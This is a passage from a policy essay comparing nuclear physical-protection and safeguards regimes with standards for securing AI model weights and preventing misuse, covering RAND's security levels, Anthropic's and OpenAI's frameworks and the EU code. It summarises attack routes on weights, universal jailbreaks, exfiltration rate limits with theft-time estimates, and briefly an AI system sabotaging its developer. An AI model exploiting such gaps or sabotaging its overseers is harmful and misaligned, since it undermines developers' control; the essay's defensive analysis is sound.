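The closest AI counterpart to INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND is a research organisation and has no power to make anyone follow its recommendations. The report lists the ways someone could steal a model, sorts the likely thieves into classes, and describes the defences that should stop each class. RAND saw a need for "a shared language" between AI developers and policymakers, and its five security levels have since become a common scale.

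The levels leave out "guarding against the misuse of legitimate APIs" and planning the response to a theft. They therefore do not address incidents like one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, learned about in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

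### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's list has 38 attack vectors, or routes towards the weights, in nine groups.

| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor does not know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor that somebody built into the login software |
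| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that a computer leaks |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

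To compile its list of 38 attacks, RAND interviewed 32 experts and looked for real cases of each attack. It kept an attack if it found a case, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely to work. For a few attacks that intelligence services use, it accepted the word of several experts that secret cases existed. The experts also scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for the leading state agencies, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them. Other attacks are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an outsider full remote control of a device.

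Money spent on blocking one route of attack does little to block the others. A company with excellent software can still lose its weights through a bribed technician or a forgotten backup.

The AI-specific group of attacks complicates having separate standards for theft and use, because some of these attacks are made through the service that customers pay for. An attacker may try to work out the weights from the model's answers, or imitate the model by distillation. At SL3, RAND therefore wants companies to block suspicious queries and limit how many requests one set of credentials can make. A company might well use the same monitoring software against customers who ask for malware. The two standards would then have an interface in the nuclear sense, and engineers who adjusted the software for one purpose would have to check that they had not weakened it for the other.

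### Five levels, five classes of attacker

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
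| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states care about most |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover them. Employees can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, much like the two-person rule at a nuclear plant. Staff search the premises for intruders and hidden devices, an elite outside team tries to break in, and decoys help expose intruders. The company also needs two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

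SL5 is far more disruptive. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except in production use. Nobody enters unsupervised, and hardware and software come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Engineers may not plug in an outside device, even to fix an urgent fault. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, but an administrator's account that opened all eight would reduce them to one, just as a single flood disabled several defences at Fukushima. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

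The exception for production use is large because a commercial model has to serve customers over the internet. A deployed model is more like the fuel in a running reactor, which guards have to protect while other people use it, than like a plutonium store, which can stay shut for weeks.

Even a good defence may fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If a system stops 95 per cent of the operations against it and a state makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. One success can be enough because the thief may take the whole model, whereas someone who steals a can of plutonium gets only part of the store.

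The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. There is little public evidence to settle this. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would work, and RAND's definition claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations.

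### Grading thieves and grading models

RAND's attacker classes resemble a design basis threat, since both describe the attackers first and derive the defences from that description. But a government writes the nuclear version from secret intelligence and requires operators to defend against it. RAND's classes are public, and RAND doesn't specify which of them a company has to withstand. The levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Publishing the classes does little harm, because they are too general to reveal a weakness at any particular company. Letting companies choose among them is a bigger problem, since stronger security costs money and slows research.

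Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers also assumes a foreign government that steals in secret, though its list of attack vectors includes "military takeover" and it warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. The guards at the plutonium store had the same difficulty with their own government.

The nuclear system has a clearer way to decide what needs protecting. Instruments can establish that a can holds two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, which puts it in Category I whoever owns it. The size of a model's file is a poor guide to the harm it could do, so a graded standard for AI has to rank models by capability, such as whether they can help an amateur make a pathogen. Developers can only estimate this with tests. RAND called such assessment "a nascent field" and suggested that strict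 security might apply by default to risky-looking models that nobody has assessed yet.

Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the technology blog rud.is, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to measure improvement. Similarly, a scale that stops at one kilogram cannot distinguish Category II plutonium from Category I. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction.

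A standard against theft also has to grade what a thief would get, which may differ from what customers get. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but different filters. Anyone who stole the weights would have them without the filters, so both products need the same protection against theft, even if one is much safer to offer to the public.

### Nothing missing from the shelf

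An inventory check can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, so the company has to notice the copying as it happens or find traces of it later in its logs, which a skilled intruder will try to alter. At SL4, RAND recommends protecting the logs with hardware. Most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so a company that has noticed nothing can't be sure that it still has the only copy.

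Recovering stolen weights is just as uncertain, because police who seize a disk of them have no way to know whether the thief made another copy. With plutonium, police can measure the contents of the stolen can to confirm that they have it all back. The company can still use its model after a theft, and a stolen copy becomes outdated as better models appear, while plutonium keeps for thousands of years. But this won't help much if the copy is already good enough to do serious harm.

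The defenders' main physical advantage is the size of the weights file, which makes it slow to copy. At SL4, RAND wants hardware that slows copying further by limiting the output rate. A model's answers are much smaller than its weights, so they can still get through. Suppose a service needs 100 kilobytes a second for its answers, and the hardware allows no more. A thief who took over the entire connection would need about 116 days to copy out a terabyte, and customers would notice that they were getting no answers. A thief who used a tenth of the connection to avoid notice would need more than three years.

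A popular service with a thousand times as much traffic would need 100 megabytes a second, and the same theft would then take less than three hours. The company could divide the service into a thousand units with separate limits, but this would help only if a thief could not control many of them at once. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The size of the service probably explains some of the disagreement.

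### From a benchmark to a standard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, using the same five classes of attacker. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of improvements could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing.

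Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Limiting the server's output does not stop an engineer who remembers an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways know-how can get out, and recommend dividing information so that few people know all of it, with stricter divisions at higher security levels. They also let a company choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. Choosing separate levels is sensible, but access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

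Several groups are trying to make SL5 achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it in the United States. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for data centers where a trained model could answer requests under SL5 protection. Answering requests at that level was the weak point in the 2024 benchmark. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction.

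Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in May 2026. Thiergart co-leads a task force on SL5, which has more than 50 members from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and the national security field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A June update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in ten families and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It adapts a US government catalogue of security controls and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. But the task force is a project within a non-profit and cannot require any company to adopt the standard.

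### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that the AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but said nobody had stated this publicly. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If both estimates are right, the companies gained roughly one level in a year and a half and remain exposed to the attackers who would most want the weights.

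Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, as saying on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

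The best evidence probably comes from Anthropic itself, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in stronger protections and did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

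Just before the Financial Times report, US officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. The officials did not think the risk was immediate or widespread, but encryption is one of the defences RAND's benchmarks rely on, starting at SL1.

Some of the recent break-ins did not require great resources. The Indian Express reports that in July three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached internal systems, including the repository that held most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI said the repository does not contain model weights. In October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and read staff discussions of sensitive model details, while Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic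 account records. Neither case shows that anyone came close to copying a model, but both companies should worry that small firms got this far.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. In October, federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), citing the criminal complaint, reports that he had been near the room nearly a dozen times the previous month without authorization to use it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) adds that security staff later found a second device in a bag with his wallet and identity card. These are allegations, and the reports do not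 describe a trial.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken any weights, source code or customer data. A microphone could not have captured the weights, but it could have picked up the know-how that executives and researchers discuss. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that a specialist team found the device during a search for surveillance equipment. RAND recommends such searches at SL3 for the places that hold the weights, and OpenAI evidently searched meeting rooms as well. The team found the device about two days after somebody planted it, but the room had no security camera at the time of the planting.

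In the same newspaper investigation, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been warning about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and has restricted access to sensitive work. According to a single source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, which would be a serious commitment.

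### Who could confirm a claimed level

No public authority awards RAND's levels, so a newspaper's description of a system as "SL3" reflects someone's judgement of a system that readers can't examine. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warned that deciding whether a real system meets them is difficult and even controversial. The benchmarks require outside reviews from SL2 upwards, but a company that commissions its own review can usually decide how much of it to publish.

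In later work, RAND outlined four ways to organise the checking:

- The government sets and enforces standards for developers of high-risk models.
- The government authorises developers who want to supply federal agencies.
- An industry consortium certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, with more help and intelligence from the government.

Physical protection at nuclear sites works in the first way, and this seems the best choice for model weights too. Authorisation for federal use would not cover a company that didn't want federal customers, and a consortium might hesitate to fail a leading member. The government also knows things about foreign hackers that companies don't. Rosen argues that the companies need classified threat assessments, and a regulator could use these to write a design basis threat. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser,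 told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Government inspections can be unreliable. At Y-12, federal officials gave high ratings based on the contractors' own assessments. A mock theft would be harder to fake, and RAND's SL4 tests already include attempts to smuggle weights out. A regulator could send its own team to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights and record how much of it left the building before anyone cut the connection. The regulator would have to keep the details secret until the company had fixed the weaknesses the team exploited.

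## AI rules that already separate theft from misuse

Anthropic and the European Union have both written rules that treat theft and misuse separately, although in both sets of rules a single finding about what a model can do often triggers both kinds of protection. Theft and misuse also require different tests. A regulator could test an AI company's defences against theft by trying to smuggle out a dummy weights file, but that would not show whether a customer could get help with a biological weapon. To find that out, the regulator would have to open an account and ask the model for help.

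### Anthropic's two standards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, arranged protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a deployment standard, to prevent customers and employees from misusing a model, and a security standard, to prevent anyone from stealing it. Anthropic had to move a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3 if the model reached a "capability threshold", or if tests could not show that it was safely below one.

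A model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both ASL-3 standards then applied.

Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under both standards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed them. A plutonium store manager would likewise keep an unlabelled can in the vault until someone had measured it.

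| | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability | Protect the weights against most attackers |
| Main measures | Filters on requests and answers, later review of conversations, rewards for reporting weaknesses, vetting of exempt customers | Two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, a list of permitted software, decoys |
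| Not covered | Unrelated harms, tricks that work only occasionally, single facts that are easy to look up | State operations aimed at Anthropic, about ten private groups with state-level resources, sophisticated insiders |
| Last resort | Withdraw the model | Delete the weights |

The deployment measures mainly target "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of wording requests that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions across many questions. Anthropic's biosecurity advisers told the company that making a weapon takes a long time and many steps, several of which can fail, so a would-be attacker needs repeated help and would have little use for a single leaked formula.

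Separate language models therefore filter requests and answers in real time, blocking a narrow range of harmful content, initially only content about biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards and can detect jailbreaks that the filters missed. Anthropic then generates many variations of each jailbreak and retrains the filters to recognise them, which it expects to take days to weeks.

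The filters have to be narrow because harmless customers far outnumber dangerous ones. To use invented figures, suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the harmless ones would stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Many of the people such filters wrongly block will be biologists, so Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have obeyed its usage rules.

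Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, one of the measures RAND recommends. In its policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2 per cent.

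The deployment standard tolerates far more failure than the standard for preventing theft. Under the deployment standard, the company should expect jailbreaks and fix them before they help anyone much. This makes sense when an attacker needs weeks of answers from the model, but the company can't undo a theft.

### The attackers left out

Anthropic reasonably based the ASL-3 security standard's exclusions on the threat the standard was written for. A state with its own weapons programme would gain little from a model that brings a science graduate up to a basic level of weapons skill, so Anthropic saw no need to stop that state at ASL-3.

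ASL-3's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders is harder to accept. Anthropic used the term for people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The two-person rule in a plutonium vault is meant to restrain people with this kind of access. Anthropic also had a two-person rule, but its standard did not promise that the rule would stop them. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

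Before version 2.2, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it put the standard into effect. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the weapons threat involves many people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than a theft, and the few employees able to steal the weights do not change the risk much.

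That argument works for an employee who steals a model for his own use, but it works less well for one who puts the file on the internet, where anyone with enough computing power could run it without filters. A single theft would then produce the large number of unguarded users that Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic may be right that such an employee is unlikely, but the small number of people with access is not enough to show it, since one such employee would be sufficient.

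### Where the two standards separate

The capability thresholds did not always trigger both standards.

| What the model can do | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | no upgrade specified | ASL-3 |
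| Dramatically speed up AI progress | no upgrade specified | at least ASL-4 |

For the two research thresholds, Anthropic also had to argue, or expected to have to argue, that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The security standard in the third row is an odd choice, because Anthropic states in its changelog that this threat, an AI system sabotaging the company from within, generally does not depend on theft. Controls on access to the weights might also restrict such a system, but Anthropic wrote the standard's threat list with human attackers in mind.

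The fourth row is easier to understand because a rival developer or a foreign government would badly want a model that speeds up AI research, while an ordinary customer who uses it to improve a chatbot poses no danger. The same model could need strong security against theft but only loose terms of use, just as ten tonnes of natural uranium need inspectors but very little guarding.

The two standards also apply at different times. Under Anthropic's policy, the company could keep training a model once it met the security standard, even if it did not yet meet the deployment standard. A model in training has no customers to misuse it, but a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Under a combined standard, a company would have to either finish its filters before it had a model to test them on or leave the weights poorly guarded until release.

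### What version 3 kept and dropped

Anthropic (2026) replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0 on 24 February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, keeps the ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them. It no longer lists controls for future levels, an approach the company had found too rigid. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong protections of their own. It argues that if one careful developer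 stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some force, but a company under commercial pressure would find it convenient whether or not it was true.

The recommendations call for a single strong argument instead of separate standards. For the original weapons threshold, a developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing its weights. Misuse and theft still require different measures. Misuse by customers requires restrictions on the model's behaviour that are hard to get round, and theft requires what Anthropic describes as precautions against "opportunistic theft".

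That phrase sets a weak standard. In 2025 Anthropic used almost the same words for ASL-2 security and required stronger security for this capability. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, the industry recommendation rises to roughly RAND's SL4, while Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. A reader who looked only at the recommendations could easily overestimate what Anthropic has committed to.

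The advantage of a single argument is that the company can spend money where it most reduces the total risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 2 per cent through customer misuse and 1 per cent through theft, and the same budget could either halve the first with better filters or reduce the second by a tenth with better security. The filters are the better buy. But the numbers in a real argument would be uncertain, and a company that found security expensive could use an optimistic estimate of its filters to offset weak protection against theft. Separate standards make that harder because the company has to meet each one.

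### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code, applies only to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to five to fifteen companies, but warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

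The chapter makes this division in two consecutive commitments. Commitment 5 requires "safety mitigations" that hold up under attack. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users at first. Commitment 6 requires "security mitigations" to protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

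Commitment 6 requires the company to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", in light of the models' current and expected capabilities. Unlike Anthropic's rules, the measure makes no exception for the insiders closest to the weights. It does not explicitly list states. A company whose models interest foreign intelligence services should include them among its expected attackers, but it makes the first judgement itself, whereas a nuclear operator receives its design basis threat from the government.

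The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. Guarding it would achieve little, since a thief could download the better model for free. The safety commitment has no matching exemption. This difference makes sense because running a large model takes hardware and some skill, and a cheap online service without filters would reach many people who have neither. A harder problem with the security exemption is that a model could be inferior at most tasks and still be unusually good at finding flaws in software.

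The code links the two commitments again through risk tiers and reporting. Each company divides every serious risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and states which safety and security measures it would need at each tier. It then describes both sets of measures in one report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the security measures meet the Security Goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's.

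The AI Office receives this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The Office therefore sees much more than the public does, but the report also puts the weaknesses of a company's filters and the plan of its defences in one document. The Office will need good security for the same reason that Iran objects to telling inspectors where its uranium is. Separate reports with separate lists of readers would reduce the damage from a leak.

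Signing the code is optional, and a developer may show compliance with the Act in another way, but the Act's duties are legally binding. According to the European Commission, its AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement actions that would begin in August 2026.

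These powers suit misuse better than theft. If officials find that a model gives dangerous help, they can end the service across the EU by recalling the model. After a theft, a recall would cut off lawful customers but not the thief, who would still have a copy of the weights. The Commission can act against theft only beforehand, by asking how a company protects its weights and whether anyone has tested those protections.

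### OpenAI and a model with restricted skills

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. It grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and in the 2025 version, a High rating in cybersecurity called for both stronger security and stronger protections against misuse. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The restriction therefore depends on both the capability and the customer. A company that defends power stations may need help with an attack technique that OpenAI would refuse to explain to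 a stranger. Only a use standard can draw such distinctions, because anyone who steals the weights gets the model without its filters.

### Licensing a plant or watching its owner

Use standards have borrowed a good deal from nuclear safety, whether or not deliberately. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard required the company to map how people could misuse the model, build several layers of protection, test them, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was no longer acceptable. This is close to a safety case, and according to Anthropic's changelog, the 2024 revision drew on safety case methods. In both, the operator has to show that the plant or model is safe, and critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

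A nuclear operator may not start its reactor until a regulator has accepted the case. The AI rules require no such approval. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on both standards, then informed the board and a trust that oversees the company. Under the European code, a developer must give its report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It may send the report up to 15 working days late if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies a shorter report at once. Officials may therefore first read the full argument when the model already has customers.

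Exemptions for vetted customers are more like safeguards. For example, a vaccine laboratory might get access to a model without the usual biological filters. The laboratory is fully authorised to use the model, as a state is to hold its declared plutonium, so the remaining worry is that it will divert the model to a forbidden purpose. Anthropic keeps monitoring such customers and can turn the filters back on. The earliest IAEA safeguards often began similarly, with a supplier setting conditions on what the buyer did.

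The comparison between Anthropic and the IAEA has limits. Anthropic can act at once, which the IAEA cannot, but it also earns money from the laboratory it is watching. An inspector can count the cans in a plutonium store, but Anthropic sees only a log of conversations and cannot tell from it what the laboratory's staff do with the answers.

Neither kind of check deals with a company that misuses its own model. Version 3.4 comes closest. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", which is nearly the same problem that nuclear safeguards address. But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic does not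 promise to follow it unilaterally.

The policy does require Anthropic to commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether the results were good. Anthropic must also have an independent reviewer examine its risk report if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees nearly everything and may publish its disagreements. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the trust's approval, and its chief executive decides what to do about the review. A state may refuse individual IAEA inspectors, but it could not choose its own on these terms.

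### One test for two standards

The nuclear cases give good reasons for keeping the standards separate. Anthropic needed biosecurity specialists to work out what a dangerous customer would ask and professional hackers to find a way to the model weights, and few people could judge both. The two groups may also need different secrecy rules, because a developer that finds a new jailbreak may have to warn its competitors, but they have no use for a plan of its network. A single strict rule could hold back such warnings, as happened with the American order on portable pumps.

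One objection is that the standards are not really separate if the same test triggers both. The nuclear regimes use different triggers. The strictest physical protection starts at two kilograms of plutonium, safeguards inspectors plan around eight kilograms, and safety engineers consider how close together the cans are. Safeguards also have their own inspector, the IAEA, although many countries assign safety and physical protection to the same regulator. An AI company usually runs one set of capability tests and applies the result to both standards, so if the tests miss a dangerous capability, both standards may stay too low.

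A shared test resembles the flood that disabled several of Fukushima's defences together, but backup generators can replace each other, whereas filters cannot stop theft and secure storage cannot stop misuse by customers. Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability one time in ten. With a shared test, 10 per cent of dangerous models get neither set of protections. With two tests that fail independently, each controlling one standard, only 1 per cent get neither, but another 18 per cent get just one. An attacker who can try both routes therefore finds a gap in 19 per cent of the models instead of 10.

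Separate tests for separate standards could therefore make things worse. A second test helps if a positive result on either one triggers both standards, because the share of dangerous models with a gap in protection then falls to 1 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, since two tests of the same model would probably share some blind spots. More harmless models would also get expensive protection they did not need.

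The shared test therefore justifies sharing evidence but not merging the rules. Guards and inspectors both use a state's plutonium accounts but apply different thresholds to them, and Anthropic's research thresholds, which raised only security requirements, show that an AI company can do the same. Sharing a test does make honest testing more important, because a company that underrates its own model escapes both standards at once. Under Anthropic's policy, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would also have to delay its release.

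## Proposals for IAEA-style inspection of AI

Anthropic has more say over who checks it than a state has under ordinary IAEA safeguards. Under an AI version of these safeguards, inspectors not chosen by the developer would check that the companies and governments that lawfully hold powerful models keep their commitments. IAEA inspectors similarly check that a state's plutonium is where the state claims.

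In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate that May, as Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

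Under OpenAI's proposal, an international authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model and set the level of security they needed. These powers go well beyond those of the IAEA. Its inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material, but they cannot order a state to hire more guards or keep a reactor shut until the operator improves its safety case. OpenAI's authority would combine the roles of all three nuclear regimes, so the comparison with the IAEA makes it sound more familiar than it is. It would also hold the security plans of every leading developer, which creates the same risk of a leak as at the EU's AI Office.

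OpenAI expected international inspection to be introduced in stages, with companies first adopting some of the rules voluntarily and individual countries then imposing them. It also raised the possibility of a collective limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. Inspectors could enforce such a limit only if everyone agreed on how to measure capability, and some of Anthropic's tests are already too easy to measure further improvement in its best models.

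### Red lines and a hotline

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September 2026, uses "safeguards" more loosely than the IAEA does. The experts were Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

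Sisson proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI systems that decide by themselves to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

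The proposals, as Reuters describes them, include no inspectors or declarations, and they resemble Cold War crisis management more than safeguards. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a country under attack could see the damage to its network but not whether a person had approved the operation. A hotline might help to settle that question, but Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has pointed out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

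The official talks between the US and China are even less likely to produce inspectors soon. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating them as an arms control negotiation. It describes even agreeing on red lines, such as on model theft, as too ambitious for the next phase.

Nuclear history suggests one reason for this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop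 more countries from getting the bomb.

Some AI proposals could easily meet the same objection as the Baruch Plan. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a system modelled on the NPT in which only states with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful AI chips. China might well question who would decide whether its regulation was good enough.

### Chips, weights and users

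*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates theft from misuse much as the two proposed AI standards would. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They recommend three kinds of control to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

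| Control | What it covers | Precedent they compare it to |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | The location of advanced AI chips | Controls on fissile material and chemical weapons precursors |
| Information security | The weights of the most advanced models | Controls on other sensitive information |
| AI security | Malicious use of a model | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

For compute security, governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories of chips and locate them using features such as geolocation. Information security corresponds to a weight security standard, and AI security covers much of what a use standard would.

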